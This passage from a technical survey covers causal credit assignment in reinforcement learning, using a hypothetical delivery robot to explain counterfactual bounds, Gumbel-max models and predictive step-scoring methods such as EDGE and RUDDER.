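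With a different cue, the habit largely disappeared when 70% or fewer of the training examples with the cue were factual questions. Yang and colleagues attached programming-related cues to the maths problems, but these did not cause a comparable rise in unnecessary Python calls. They suggest this is because the model had made little progress on those problems. However, they trained only one model per condition and planted the cues themselves, so the experiment does not show how often such habits arise in ordinary training.

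### Detecting causal confusion by changing features

Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *ReCCoVER*, developed a way to look for causal confusion before deploying an agent. They demonstrated it on a simulated taxi that picks up a passenger on a five-by-five grid and drives to a destination. They added a passenger description that normally predicts the destination. To produce a confused agent, they scrambled the destination it saw during training, so that it had to rely on the description.

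ReCCoVER first finds critical states, which have a higher value than any state the agent can reach from them in one step. In the taxi task there were 16, all just before a pick-up or a drop-off. In each critical state, the method changes one feature at a time and keeps only the changes that produce unfamiliar situations. Gajcin and Dusparic set the threshold so that a situation counts as unfamiliar if it occurred at most once in the agent's recorded experience. This left about nine unfamiliar situations per critical state.

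The agent then acts for three steps in each altered situation. If it fails, the change may have made the task impossible, so ReCCoVER also runs policies that learned the task without certain features. If one of them does much better than the agent, the task was possible, and the method flags the state as a case of causal confusion.

The method flagged four of the 16 states, one for each possible destination. In each, the taxi was about to drop off its passenger, and changing the destination made the confused agent fail. A policy that ignored the description did much better. The method correctly flagged none of the pick-up states, since the destination does not matter until the passenger is on board.

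In a second task, the agent drove behind another car towards a traffic light, and it had learned in training to copy that car and ignore the light. ReCCoVER found two critical states and flagged one, in which the light was red but the car in front drove on. The agent can't ignore the other car throughout the task, because it has to avoid hitting it. A feature can therefore be misleading in only some states.

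Gajcin and Dusparic retrained both agents to use the recommended features in the problematic situations, and ReCCoVER then flagged nothing. This is weak evidence that the correction worked, because they used the same method to choose the correction and to test it. They also knew what confusion to expect, tried only four of the 32 possible feature subsets in the taxi task, and examined the flagged cases by hand. They call the work exploratory, and it is unclear whether the method would find confusion they had not planted.

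ReCCoVER needs the agent and a simulator, so an analyst who has only a log can't use it. Even a correct diagnosis may not explain a past outcome. For example, relying on the description did no harm in episodes where it matched the destination, so that reliance can't explain why one of those episodes failed.

### What an analyst can check in the log

An analyst can start by measuring how narrow the trajectories are, for example by counting how many different actions the agent took in the same state. Checking which combinations of features occur is also useful. If a green signal never occurs with the lower path in the T-Maze log, the analyst can't use the log to separate the effect of the signal from that of the location. The combinations matter more than how random the policy is, since in Key2Door even random movement leaves the location and the key closely linked.

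The analyst should also find out whether the log mixes several policies or checkpoints (versions of an agent saved at different points in training). Suppose the delivery robot at first tosses a coin to decide whether to call for help, and gradually learns to call only when the route is blocked. The building stays the same, with 40% of its routes blocked.

| Probability of a call, blocked route | Probability of a call, clear route | Success with a call | Success without a call | Difference in points |
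|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 74% | 60% | +14 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 61% | 73% | −12 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 53% | 78% | −25 |
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 80% | −30 |

If someone made the robot call in every episode, 74% of deliveries would succeed whichever of these policies it had been using. Only the observed difference changes with the policy. An analyst who sees that difference shift between checkpoints knows that the raw association is not a fixed property of the environment, even without knowing the true effect.

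This comparison requires a separate calculation for each checkpoint. Later checkpoints tend to succeed more often for many reasons, so any habit that developed during training will look beneficial in a pooled log. An association that stays the same across checkpoints may still be misleading. *Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of daylight and heavy traffic, which occur together because of people's daily routines, whatever policy a self-driving car follows.

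The most useful episodes are those where something outside the agent's control, such as ice or a randomly inserted action, knocked it off its usual path. Suppose the agent in the T-Maze sees a green signal and then slips from the upper path to the lower one. If it goes by its location, it continues to the purple goal and receives −1, so arriving at that goal no longer predicts a reward of +1.

If it remembers the signal, however, it will return to the green goal and receive +1. Arriving at either goal then still predicts +1, even though placing the agent at one of them at random would not reliably produce that reward. It is therefore better to compare the agent's location immediately after the slip with the goal that gives the reward in that episode. In this episode, the agent is on the lower path but the green goal gives the reward, whether or not the agent remembers the signal.

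## Stating the causal question before computing anything

We have already calculated four figures from the delivery robot's log for the benefit of a call for help, ranging from 10 to 20 percentage points. All four are correct because each covers a different set of deliveries. To say that a step caused a failure, an analyst has to choose which set to measure and make several other choices like it.

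### Choices that change the answer

Zhang defines the effect of a step as

$$\Delta_u(q;\rho) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,R(\tau^{u \leftarrow a}) - R(\tau^{u \leftarrow a'}) \;\big|\; \text{same } z_u,\; a' \sim q,\; \rho\,\big]$$

Here *u* is the unit, the piece of the trajectory under examination, and $z_u$ is the state just before it. The agent took action *a*, and $a'$ is the reference action, drawn from a distribution *q*. $R$ is the result of the whole trajectory $\tau$. The symbol $\rho$ covers the rest of the set-up: how the agent continues afterwards, how far ahead to look, how to score the result and how to treat chance events.

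Each choice changes the answer for the robot.

| Choice | Comparison | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | Calling or not, on blocked routes | +20 |
| | Calling or not, on all routes | +14 |
| Unit | Inspecting and calling, compared with doing neither | +32 |
| | A clear route, compared with a blocked one | +36 |
| Reference action | Not calling on a blocked route, compared with calling | −20 |
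| | Not calling on a blocked route, compared with the robot's usual behaviour | −16 |
| Continuation | Inspecting, if the robot then calls as usual | +14.4 |
| | Inspecting, if the robot then never calls | +20 |
| Measure of success | Calling on a clear route, counting only deliveries | +10 |
| | Calling on a clear route, if a call costs as much as 0.15 of a delivery | −5 |

A unit can be one action, several actions together or a feature of the state. For language models, Zhang's units include tokens (the word fragments a model produces one at a time), segments of reasoning, whole turns, tool calls and messages between agents.

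Comparing not calling with the robot's usual behaviour gives a smaller difference than comparing it with always calling, because the robot usually fails to call on 20% of blocked routes. Its usual success rate on those routes is 46%, compared with 50% if it always called. The −16 in the table is the advantage of not calling relative to the usual behaviour.

In a larger example, *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) divides the credit for a success among the 13 steps of an agent that fetches a key, unlocks a door and reaches a goal. The division changes with the reference, even though the trajectory stays the same. If the reference is an agent that moves at random, all the steps up to the door receive nearly equal credit, because a mistake at any of them could ruin the attempt. If the reference is an agent that always heads for the goal by the shortest path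 and ignores walls, the steps after the door receive almost no credit, because that agent would have taken them too.

The effect of inspecting depends on what the robot does afterward, because calls partly make up for blocked routes. A robot that never calls therefore gains more from preventing a blockage.

The horizon, or how far ahead the analyst looks, can also matter. If the staff who help with one delivery are then unavailable for the next, a call may look good over one delivery but bad over a day.

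### When a comparison gives the effect of a step

Zhang proves that, once the question is fixed, a paired experiment gives an unbiased estimate of $\Delta_u$. The experimenter restores the same state before the step and runs the agent on from there twice, once with the action taken and once with the reference action. Both actions must be possible in that state, and both runs must use the same continuation, horizon, scoring and treatment of chance. The experimenter repeats this many times, and the estimate is the average difference between the paired results. For software agents, the state includes things that no transcript shows, so restoring it can be difficult.

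If someone repeatedly restores the robot to a blocked route and runs it once with help and once without, the average difference will approach 20 points whether the two runs in each pair share random numbers or draw them separately. Sharing affects only the precision of the estimate. If a single random number decides both runs, so that a delivery that succeeds without help also succeeds with it, about a third as many pairs give the same precision.

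A log contains no such pairs, and Zhang lists two conditions that must hold instead. The first is exchangeability, which means that among episodes with the same recorded state, those in which the agent took one action had the same prospects as those in which it took the other. The second is positivity, which means that the log contains both actions in each relevant kind of state. The robot's log meets both conditions for calls because it records whether the route was blocked, nothing else influenced the decision to call, and the robot sometimes called and sometimes did not on both blocked and unblocked routes.

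### A log that leaves the sign of an effect open

Zhang uses an abstract example to prove that a log may not reveal whether an action helped or harmed. A software agent can illustrate it. The agent runs on server 0 or server 1 with equal probability, and the log does not record which. It has two tools, also numbered 0 and 1, and a rule outside the log makes it use the tool that matches its server's number. It always reads the same text and always succeeds.

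The log therefore contains tool 1 in half the episodes, tool 0 in the other half, and success in all of them. It shows how tool 1 performs on server 1 and how tool 0 performs on server 0. The other two combinations never occur, so they could have any result. Here are two possible worlds:

| Server | Tool | In the log? | Result in world A | Result in world B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Yes | Success | Success |
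| 0 | 0 | Yes | Success | Success |
| 1 | 0 | No | Failure | Success |
| 0 | 1 | No | Success | Failure |

In world A, tool 1 works on both servers and tool 0 works on only one. The agent would succeed 100% of the time if it always used tool 1 and 50% of the time if it always used tool 0, so the effect of choosing tool 1 is +50 points. In world B the tools' roles are reversed, and the effect is −50 points. Both worlds produce the same log, however many episodes it contains, so no method that uses only the log can tell them apart.

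Recording the server would not solve the problem either. It would restore exchangeability but not positivity, since each tool would still appear on only one server. Someone would have to try tool 0 on server 1, or know enough about the tools to predict what would happen. The example is extreme because the hidden server fully determines the action. If the agent sometimes used the other tool and the log recorded the server, standard methods could estimate the effect.

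### Writing the claim down

Zhang proposes a form, the CA-ID Card (CA for credit assignment, ID for identification), on which researchers state what a credit figure means and what supports it. This is how an analyst might complete it for the robot:

| Field | Entry for the robot |
|---|---|
| Unit and quantity | One call on a blocked route, compared with no call; change in the chance of delivery |
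| State before the step | Whether the route is blocked, as recorded in the log |
| Source of the comparison | Matched episodes from the log; nobody reran anything |
| What happens afterwards | The robot drives on as usual; the score is 1 for a delivery and 0 otherwise |
| Support and uncertainty | 320 episodes with a call and 80 without; 20 points, 95% interval about 9 to 31 |
| Use in training | None |

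Zhang pairs the fields with checks that could prove a claim wrong. For example, researchers who use an approximate replay should compare it with an exact replay on some of the same cases. A claim fails if the sign is wrong or if the two actions never occur in comparable states.

The card comes with four grades of evidence. From strongest to weakest, they are reruns of an episode from a restored state, comparisons within a log that satisfy exchangeability and positivity, counterfactuals computed from a model of the environment, and scores that only predict the outcome. Zhang accepts that even the weakest grade can be useful, as long as nobody claims more than it supports.

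Completing the card doesn't make a claim true, as Zhang acknowledges. If the robot also responded to crowds that the log did not record, an analyst who didn't know this would complete the card the same way.

### Why one episode is harder than an average

Suppose the route was blocked, the robot did not call for help, and the delivery failed. Would the delivery have succeeded if the robot had called? On blocked routes, 30% of deliveries succeed without help and 50% succeed with it. These rates are exact in the example, but they are not enough to answer the question.

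Every blocked delivery belongs to one of four groups: it would succeed either way, fail either way, succeed only with help, or succeed only without help. Let *a* be the proportion that would succeed either way. Then 0.5 − *a* would succeed only with help, and 0.3 − *a* only without it. As neither proportion can be negative, *a* lies between 0 and 0.3. The delivery in question failed without help, which is true of 70% of blocked deliveries, so the probability that a call would have saved it is

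$$P(Y_1 = 1 \mid Y_0 = 0) = \frac{0.5 - a}{0.7}$$

This is 0.2/0.7 (29%) when *a* is 0.3 and 0.5/0.7 (71%) when *a* is 0. Knowing that the robot did not call adds no information, because it decides by chance when the route is blocked.

The value of *a* depends on how the two possible versions of a delivery share their chance events. The table gives three possibilities for 100 blocked deliveries.

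| How chance works | Succeed either way | Only with help | Only without help | Fail either way | Would a call have saved the failed delivery? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luck that is good enough without help is also good enough with it | 30 | 20 | 0 | 50 | 20 of 70 (29%) |
| Luck with help is unrelated to luck without it | 15 | 35 | 15 | 35 | 35 of 70 (50%) |
| Luck that is good enough without help is never good enough with it | 0 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 50 of 70 (71%) |

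All three rows have 30 successes without help and 50 with it, so the average effect is 20 points in each. In the top row, help never harms a delivery, while in the bottom row it causes 30 deliveries to fail and saves 50. A randomised trial with a million deliveries could not distinguish the three rows, because each delivery happens only once, either with help or without it.

If chance affects the outcome with help independently of the outcome without it, the failure gives no information about what would have happened after a call, so the answer is the usual success rate with help.

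In general, if the success rate is $p_0$ under the action taken and $p_1$ under the alternative, the probability that the alternative would have saved a failed episode lies between

$$\frac{\max(0,\; p_1 - p_0)}{1 - p_0} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\min(p_1,\; 1 - p_0)}{1 - p_0}$$

On a clear route, where the rates are 0.8 and 0.9, the range is 50% to 100%. In the earlier key task, the range is a single value, 80%. An agent without the key always fails, so its failure is no evidence about its luck, and the calculation needs no assumption about shared chance.

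### How Gumbel-max models choose an answer

Courts face the same question in malpractice cases, where a patient must show that the injury would not have happened "but for" the doctor's mistake. Oberst and Sontag (2019) start from this example in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* and ask which patients would have fared differently under another treatment policy. They show that many structural causal models can fit the same complete set of transition probabilities and still give different answers.

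For two actions and two outcomes, a common solution is to assume monotonicity, which means that an action that raises the success rate never turns an individual success into a failure. This rules out deliveries that succeed only without help, so *a* is 0.3 and the answer for the robot is 29%. The assumption would be false if, say, a helper occasionally pushed an obstacle into the robot's way.

A step in a trajectory usually has more than two possible next states. Oberst and Sontag give an example with four, in which the agent reached state 2:

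| Next state | Probability under the action taken | Probability under the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

One way to generate the next state is to divide the line from 0 to 1 into segments whose lengths are these probabilities, then pick the state whose segment contains a random number. If the segments are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, reaching state 2 means the number was between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the alternative, the same number leads to state 3, or to state 4 if those two states swap places on the line. Both orders reproduce every probability in the table, so we cannot tell from data which one is right.

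The move to state 3 is odd, because the alternative makes state 3 less likely and leaves state 2 as likely as before. Oberst and Sontag exclude such moves with a condition they call counterfactual stability. The outcome may change from *i* to *j* only if the alternative raises the probability of *j* by a larger factor than that of *i*:

$$\frac{p'_j}{p_j} > \frac{p'_i}{p_i}$$

Here *p* is the probability under the action taken and *p′* under the alternative. In the example, only state 4 could replace state 2.

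Stability still doesn't say how often that would happen, so they choose a specific model. The Gumbel-max model draws a random number $g_j$ from a bell-like, lopsided distribution (the Gumbel distribution) for each possible next state and selects the state with the highest total:

$$S' = \arg\max_j \,\{\log p_j + g_j\}$$

This reproduces the original probabilities exactly. For the counterfactual, the analyst samples sets of random numbers that would have led to the observed state, then reuses them with *p′* in place of *p* to see which state results. *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues, 2021) derives a formula that gives a 77% chance that the agent would still have reached state 2 and a 23% chance that it would have reached state 4. For the robot, which has only two outcomes, the model gives the same 29% that follows from monotonicity.

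Oberst and Sontag tested the model as a debugging aid on 1,000 simulated sepsis patients. They learned a model of the disease from records that omitted blood glucose and diabetes, then used it to derive a new treatment policy. By standard estimates, the new policy was better than the one in the records, but it was actually much worse. The counterfactuals overestimated it just as much, but they could be examined patient by patient. In 10% of the trajectories, the patient had died and the model predicted a different outcome under the new policy. One of these cases showed that the policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The counterfactual was useful because a doctor could recognise it as implausible.

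### Objections and refinements

Lorberbom and colleagues describe each causal model as a coupling, a rule for pairing results in the actual world with results in the counterfactual one. They show that Gumbel-max does not always keep the paired results as similar as possible. In the four-state example, state 2 is equally likely under both actions, so a different coupling could keep the agent in state 2 under the other action every time it actually landed there. They also prove that with three or more outcomes, no single rule achieves the closest pairing for every set of probabilities. They propose learning a rule that serves a stated purpose, such as reducing the variance of an estimated treatment effect. That can reduce the number of samples needed to estimate an average, but it is not evidence that the rule describes what would have happened to a particular patient.

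Li and colleagues' method for dividing credit among steps uses independent chance instead. It reuses the recorded result when the state and action match the log, and draws a new one when either differs. For the robot, this gives the 50% answer. Li and colleagues point out that any environment of this type can be represented this way without changing its best policy. That is a good defence of the assumption for training an agent, but someone explaining a single failed delivery still needs a reason to prefer 50% to 29%.

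*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) gives formulas that directly calculate the range of answers across all compatible models. Earlier general methods had to solve an optimisation problem that grows exponentially with the number of states and actions. Without further assumptions, the formulas give the robot's range of 29% to 71%.

Ranges this wide become almost useless over many steps, so Lally and colleagues add stability and a condition called counterfactual monotonicity. Under counterfactual monotonicity, an outcome that was possible but didn't happen can't be more likely in the counterfactual than it normally is after the alternative action. They argue for it with a small example in which Gumbel-max raises the probability of such an outcome from 60% to 65%. Data can't test whether that increase is unreasonable, so the judgment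 rests on intuition.

With both conditions, the range for the robot is 29% to 50%. Lally and colleagues apply stability only to the observed result, a failure without help. Oberst and Sontag apply it to every possible result, which also rules out deliveries that would have succeeded without help and failed with it. That would narrow the range to 29%. In the four-state example, the chance of still reaching state 2 is between 50% and 100%, which includes the Gumbel-max answer of 77%.

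Lally and colleagues also used the ranges to choose alternative actions for past episodes, aiming for the best result under the least favourable model. In a grid world with highly unpredictable moves, they simulated alternatives to an episode that had narrowly avoided disaster, using 200 compatible models. The lowest total reward was 14 for their actions and −598 for those chosen with Gumbel-max. For an episode that had ended in disaster, both methods had the same worst result, −698. Comparing worst results favours their method, which was designed for the worst case, and Gumbel-max sometimes did better on average. Both methods were accurate when the researchers averaged over many episodes to predict how well another policy would perform. A method can therefore predict averages accurately even if its assumption about individual episodes is arbitrary.

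Analysts must usually estimate the probabilities, which adds further uncertainty. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) replaces each probability with an interval and computes limits that hold for every combination of probabilities and causal model. It then searches for the smallest set of changed actions that would have achieved a given expected return under every combination. The robot's log has only 80 blocked deliveries without a call, so the 95% interval for their success rate runs from about 20% to 40%. With a call, it runs from about 45% to 55%. Allowing for both intervals widens the original range of 29–71% to roughly 7–93%. More data would narrow the range, but never to less than 29–71% without an assumption about chance. Hidden states also add uncertainty, and *Counterfactual Analysis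 in Dynamic Latent-State Models* (Haugh and Singal, 2022) computes upper and lower limits for this case in a study of breast cancer.

### Matching the question to the evidence

| Question about the robot | Evidence needed | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Do deliveries with a call succeed less often? | A log of successes and failures | Yes, by 12 points |
| How much does a call help on blocked routes, on average? | Reruns from the same state, randomly chosen calls, or a log that satisfies exchangeability and positivity | 20 points |
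| How much does a call help over all deliveries, on average? | The same for clear routes too, and the proportion of routes that are blocked | 14 points |
| Would a call have saved this failed delivery on a blocked route? | The success rates with and without a call | Between 29% and 71% likely |
| What is the exact probability that it would have? | Those rates, and knowledge or an assumption about how chance events carry over | 29% if help never harms, 50% if chance is independent |

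## Scoring steps by how well they predict the outcome

A log may hold thousands of episodes with hundreds of steps each, too many to ask a separate causal question about every step. Researchers therefore often start by training a model to predict the outcome from the trajectory. They then find out which steps the model relied on and treat those as the important ones. This requires only the log, so they don't have to run the agent again or know how it works inside.

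Saliency methods estimate which steps a model relied on by measuring how much its prediction shifts when a step changes slightly. Attention layers give each step a weight before the rest of the network makes its prediction, and researchers read these weights as importance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021) argue in *EDGE* that such weights do not reliably reflect what the rest of the network does with the steps. Their method, also called EDGE, puts its weights in the final layer, so no further layers come between them and the prediction.

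### EDGE

EDGE begins with a recurrent network, which processes the episode one step at a time. For each step, the network produces a list of numbers that summarises the state, the action and what came before. A smaller network turns the last list into a summary of the whole episode.

EDGE then gives each step a single number by means of a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar inputs receive similar outputs. The process is additive, meaning that it sums two parts. One part treats two steps as similar if their own summaries are similar, even if they come from different episodes. The other treats them as similar if their episodes are similar. If $f_{i,t}$ is the resulting number for step *t* of episode *i*, the final layer predicts the outcome as a weighted sum:

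$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\, f_{i,t}$$

The weight $w_t$ is the importance of step *t*. If the outcome is a win or a loss, the layer converts such sums into probabilities.

In the standard version of *EDGE*, the weights are the same for every episode. A high weight for step 120 means that the step is informative across the log, whatever the agent was doing then in a particular game. To explain a single game, Guo and colleagues add the steps that correlate strongly with the generally important ones. The supplement also describes a version where another network computes separate weights for each episode.

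Guo and colleagues tested the scores on the video game Pong and on two simulated physical contests, one between a runner and a blocker and the other between a kicker and a defender. In each, they collected 2,000 games that the agent had won and found the 30 steps that were most often important. They then made the agent act at random at those steps in 500 new games. In Pong, its win rate fell by 65 percentage points, compared with 20 to 30 points when they used steps from four other predictive methods. In the physical contests, it fell by 35 and 43 points, but the best of the other methods came within about two points of those drops.

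They also replayed recorded games up to the longest unbroken run of steps that a method identified as important, replaced the actions in that run with random ones, and let the agent finish the game. Altering the steps EDGE identified changed the final reward more, relative to the number of steps altered, than altering those identified by the other methods.

### The Deep State Identifier

Liu, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos*, use only video of the episodes and the final returns, so their method works even if nobody recorded the actions. One network, the return predictor, estimates the return from the frames. Another, the detector, gives each frame a number $m_t$ between 0 and 1, and these numbers form a mask that keeps some frames and suppresses the rest. Training the detector means minimising

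$$\lambda_1\,\ell\big(G(s \circ m),\, y\big) \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_t m_t \;-\; \lambda_3\,\ell\big(G(s \circ (1-m)),\, y\big)$$

Here $G$ is the return predictor, $\ell$ is its prediction error, $y$ is the actual return, and $s \circ m$ is the video after masking. The $\lambda$s balance the three terms. The first term is small when the kept frames are enough to predict the return, and the second is small when few frames are kept. The third rewards the detector when the frames it left out predict the return badly. No actual return exists for a game with most of its frames missing, so the method depends on how well the predictor handles gaps that are rare in real games.

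In a grid world, an agent had to open doors, find a key, unlock another door and reach a ball. The researchers labelled the frames they considered critical, such as those just before the agent picked up the key. The detector's choices matched these labels with an F1 score of 80%. F1 combines the share of chosen frames that were labelled critical with the share of labelled frames that the detector chose. The detector scored 69% with only the first term of its formula. Both scores measure agreement with human intuition about the task. Nobody measured how much each state contributed to the result.

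The detector's confidence averaged 88% for frames around the opening of the locked door, 81% for an ordinary door when the agent had the key, and 67% for an ordinary door when it did not. The agent has to open an ordinary door to get to the key, so that step is as necessary as opening the locked door. It is a weaker clue to the result because agents that later fail presumably open it too. Liu and colleagues instead take the differences in confidence as a sign that the detector has learned how the doors depend on the key.

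In Pong, taking random actions at the 30 highest-scoring states lowered the win rate by 78 percentage points, or by 86 if the detector had learned from the games of several policies. Liu and colleagues compare these drops with a 65-point drop for EDGE. They list EDGE as needing the policy's parameters, although Guo and colleagues designed it to work without them.

### Turning predictions into rewards

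Some researchers use predictive scores to train agents whose rewards arrive late. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, train a recurrent network to predict the episode's return after every step. Each step then receives, as its new reward, the change in the prediction:

$$R'_t = g_t - g_{t-1}$$

$g_t$ is the prediction after step *t*, and the prediction before the first step is defined as zero. A correction at the end makes the new rewards add up to the actual return.

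Take a failed delivery in which the robot inspected the route, found it blocked anyway and called for help. With perfect predictions, RUDDER would assign these rewards:

| Step | Predicted chance of success afterwards | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Inspects the route | 74.8% | 0.748 |
| Finds the route blocked and calls for help | 50% | −0.248 |
| Fails to deliver | 0% | −0.5 |

The call has a negative reward, even though it raised the chance of success from 30% to 50%, because the reward also includes the effect of the bad news about the route. An explanation would have to separate the effect of the decision from the effect of chance. Mixing the two does not harm training, because if the robot had not called, the reward for that step would have been 0.3 − 0.748 = −0.448, which is 0.2 lower than the reward for calling.

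Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that redistributing the reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged, because every episode keeps its total reward and so every policy keeps its expected return. This holds for any redistribution that keeps the totals, even one that assigns credit poorly. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) mentions a later method that spreads the return evenly over all the steps, and an even division would also satisfy the theorem. The guarantee therefore can't show that RUDDER has found what caused a given episode's outcome. It also doesn't ensure that training will reach an optimal policy, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues describe as difficult to prove.

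How the reward is divided affects the speed of learning. On three artificial tasks with delayed rewards, RUDDER learned much faster than standard methods. In tests on 52 Atari games, an agent with RUDDER learned faster than the same agent without it in 32 games and had a higher final score in 29. In Bowling, where the points arrive at the end, RUDDER moved reward to the actions that steered the ball into the pins. These results suggest that its scores often fall on useful actions, but Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that prediction errors can create spurious rewards.

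Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment*, predict the reward at each step from the states that came before it:

$$r_t \approx g(s_t)\sum_{k<t} c(s_k) + b(s_t)$$

The term $b(s_t)$ is the prediction from the current state alone, and $c(s_k)$ is the contribution of an earlier state. The gate $g(s_t)$, which is between 0 and 1, controls whether earlier states count at step $t$. (It is unrelated to RUDDER's $g_t$.) During training, the agent receives $c(s)$ as an extra reward as soon as it enters state *s*, long before the real reward arrives.

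They tested this on a longer version of the key task. The agent had 15 steps in which it could pick up a key, then 60 steps to collect apples for small rewards, and could then open a door for a large reward if it had the key. An ordinary agent learned to collect the apples but did not reliably pick up the key. The agent with synthetic returns learned to do both. Its predictive score $c$ rose sharply when it picked up the key, which was a real cause of the large reward, and stayed near zero afterwards.

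It might not have done so if the screen had shown a symbol while the agent was carrying the key. The pickup and every later frame with the symbol would then predict the open door equally well. If two states always occur together and a reward of 1 follows, contributions of 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 0.5 each fit the data equally well. Raposo and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not determine which state gets the credit in such cases.

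Results can also vary between training runs. In the Atari game Skiing, which penalizes missed gates only at the end, the agent reached human performance with 25 times fewer steps than the previous best. But the main results come from the best four of 40 runs with different settings, and many of the others did much worse.

### What a high score can mean

A high score means that a step helps predict the outcome. The step may be a cause, as the key is, but it doesn't have to be. After a failed delivery, the robot returns to its dock with the parcel still on board, so its weight at the dock predicts the outcome perfectly, even though the extra weight is a result of the failure. If the corridors are emptier at night, the time on the robot's clock will also predict success, because the task is easier then.

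A score can also mark the moment when the result became known. If the robot's camera first shows an obstacle halfway along the route, the prediction drops at that step, although the obstacle was in place before the robot set off. In a lost game of Pong, EDGE gave its highest scores to the last few steps, in which the agent missed the ball. Guo and colleagues infer that the agent lost because it was out of position. That may be right, but missing the ball is how a player loses a point, and whatever put the agent out of position happened earlier.

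Liu and colleagues also trained their detector to distinguish between two policies that both reached the goal. It gave the highest scores to frames in which one agent wandered into an unnecessary room. Those frames are critical for identifying the policy, but the agent succeeded despite them. The detector finds whatever distinguishes the labels it learns from, so training it on "success" and "failure" labels does not restrict it to causes of the outcome.

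### Why better predictions do not solve the problem

A more accurate model does not necessarily give more trustworthy scores, and we can see why in the robot's log. For each piece of information, the table gives the highest accuracy any model can reach in predicting success or failure from it, and the true effect of changing it.

| Information | Best accuracy | Effect on the chance of success, in points |
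|---|---|---|
| None (always predict success) | 67.6% | – |
| Whether the robot inspected | 67.6% | 14.4 |
| Whether it called for help | 67.6% | 14 |
| Whether the route was blocked | 70.8% | 36 |
| All three | 70.8% | – |
| Weight at the dock | 100% | 0 |

Both of the robot's decisions substantially affect the outcome, but neither makes the prediction more accurate. Most deliveries succeed whether or not the robot inspected or called, so the best guess is the same in every case. A method that looks for the smallest set of facts that preserves accuracy would keep the route and discard both decisions. If the log included the weight, the method would keep only the weight.

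A finer measure, such as the squared error of the predicted probability, would give the call a little credit. The inspection would still get no credit once the model had the route as an input, because the route is a mediator. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this the explaining-away problem. If the only reward comes at the end and depends on the final state, the model can predict it from that state alone, without using the action that led to it. More data and better training make this worse, because they help the model identify the most informative state, which is often a late one.

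To prevent this, RUDDER gives the network the changes between consecutive steps instead of the states, so the network has to detect an event when it happens. But in the Atari experiments the network also received the current frame, so it could still have used any sign of the event that stayed on the screen.

Raposo and colleagues suggest another remedy, which they did not test. The model would use the earliest state to predict as much of the reward as possible, then use the next state to predict what remained, and so on. For the robot, this would give the inspection its full 14.4 points. It would give the call about 9 points instead of 14, because calls are more common on blocked routes and the credit for the route already includes part of their benefit. The method would also credit anything that marks an easy task from the start, such as the time of day, before it credited any decision.

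The experiments with EDGE provide further evidence that a model's accuracy is a poor guide to whether it finds the steps that mattered. The table compares how often each model predicted the winner correctly, as listed in the supplement, with the change in win rate when the agent acted at random at the steps that model chose. Rationale Net, one of the methods compared, uses one network to weight the steps and another to predict the winner from the weighted steps.

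| Method | Pong: accuracy | Pong: change in win rate | Kicker: accuracy | Kicker: change in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 88.9% | −30 | 98.3% | −38 |
| Attention | 99.9% | −25 | 98.3% | −41 |
| Rationale Net | 97.3% | −29 | 98.8% | −7 |
| EDGE | 99.9% | −65 | 99.7% | −43 |

In Pong, the attention model and EDGE predicted equally well but chose steps that affected the outcome very differently. The model behind the saliency scores could not recognise lost games, yet the steps it chose affected the outcome slightly more than those chosen by the attention model, whose predictions were nearly perfect. In the kicking game, Rationale Net was slightly more accurate than the attention model, but random actions at its chosen steps hurt the agent's performance far less.

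### What the tests at the chosen steps establish

Predictive scores can still reduce a game of 200 steps to 30 that deserve a closer look, and can do so for thousands of games without human labour. Liu and colleagues also used their scores to decide how far ahead a learning agent should look in the Atari game Seaquest. This raised the basic agent's return from 1,987 to 4,147. Trying out different fixed distances gave 3,937, and the gap between the two results is well within the variation between runs.

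The tests with random actions go further than prediction because the researchers change what the agent does. If the win rate falls, the agent's usual behaviour at those steps contributes to winning, at least compared with acting at random. To conclude that the method picked out especially important steps, one also needs to know how much the win rate falls when the agent acts at random at steps chosen by chance.

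Guo and colleagues do not report a result for randomly chosen states in their attack test, but Liu and colleagues do in theirs. Random actions at 30 randomly chosen states lowered the win rate in Pong by about 55 points. (Liu and colleagues print the figure without a minus sign, but it only makes sense as a fall.) If the two set-ups are comparable, EDGE did only about 10 points better than random selection, and the four methods it outperformed did much worse than random selection.

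Liu and colleagues also tried their detector on policies it had not seen in training. These policies came from different random seeds, amounts of training or network designs.

| Unseen policies differ in | Random states | Detector trained on one policy | Detector trained on several |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | −63 | −31 | −85 |
| Amount of training | −50 | −31 | −84 |
| Network design | −50 | −40 | −77 |

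A detector trained on data from a single policy did worse than chance on every kind of unseen policy. Its scores seem to have reflected the habits of the agent that produced the log, much as location became a proxy for the signal in the T-Maze. A more varied log largely removed the problem, but many logs come from only one policy.

A small change in the win rate can also mislead, because this test measures only how much better the agent's policy does than random actions. Suppose the robot tossed a coin to decide whether to call. Deliveries would succeed 67% of the time instead of 67.6%, because the robot would call less often on blocked routes and more often on clear ones, and the loss and the gain would almost cancel. The decision would look unimportant, even though deliveries succeed 74% of the time if the robot always calls and 60% if it never does. The test would show no change at all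 for inspections, because the robot already tosses a coin to decide on them.

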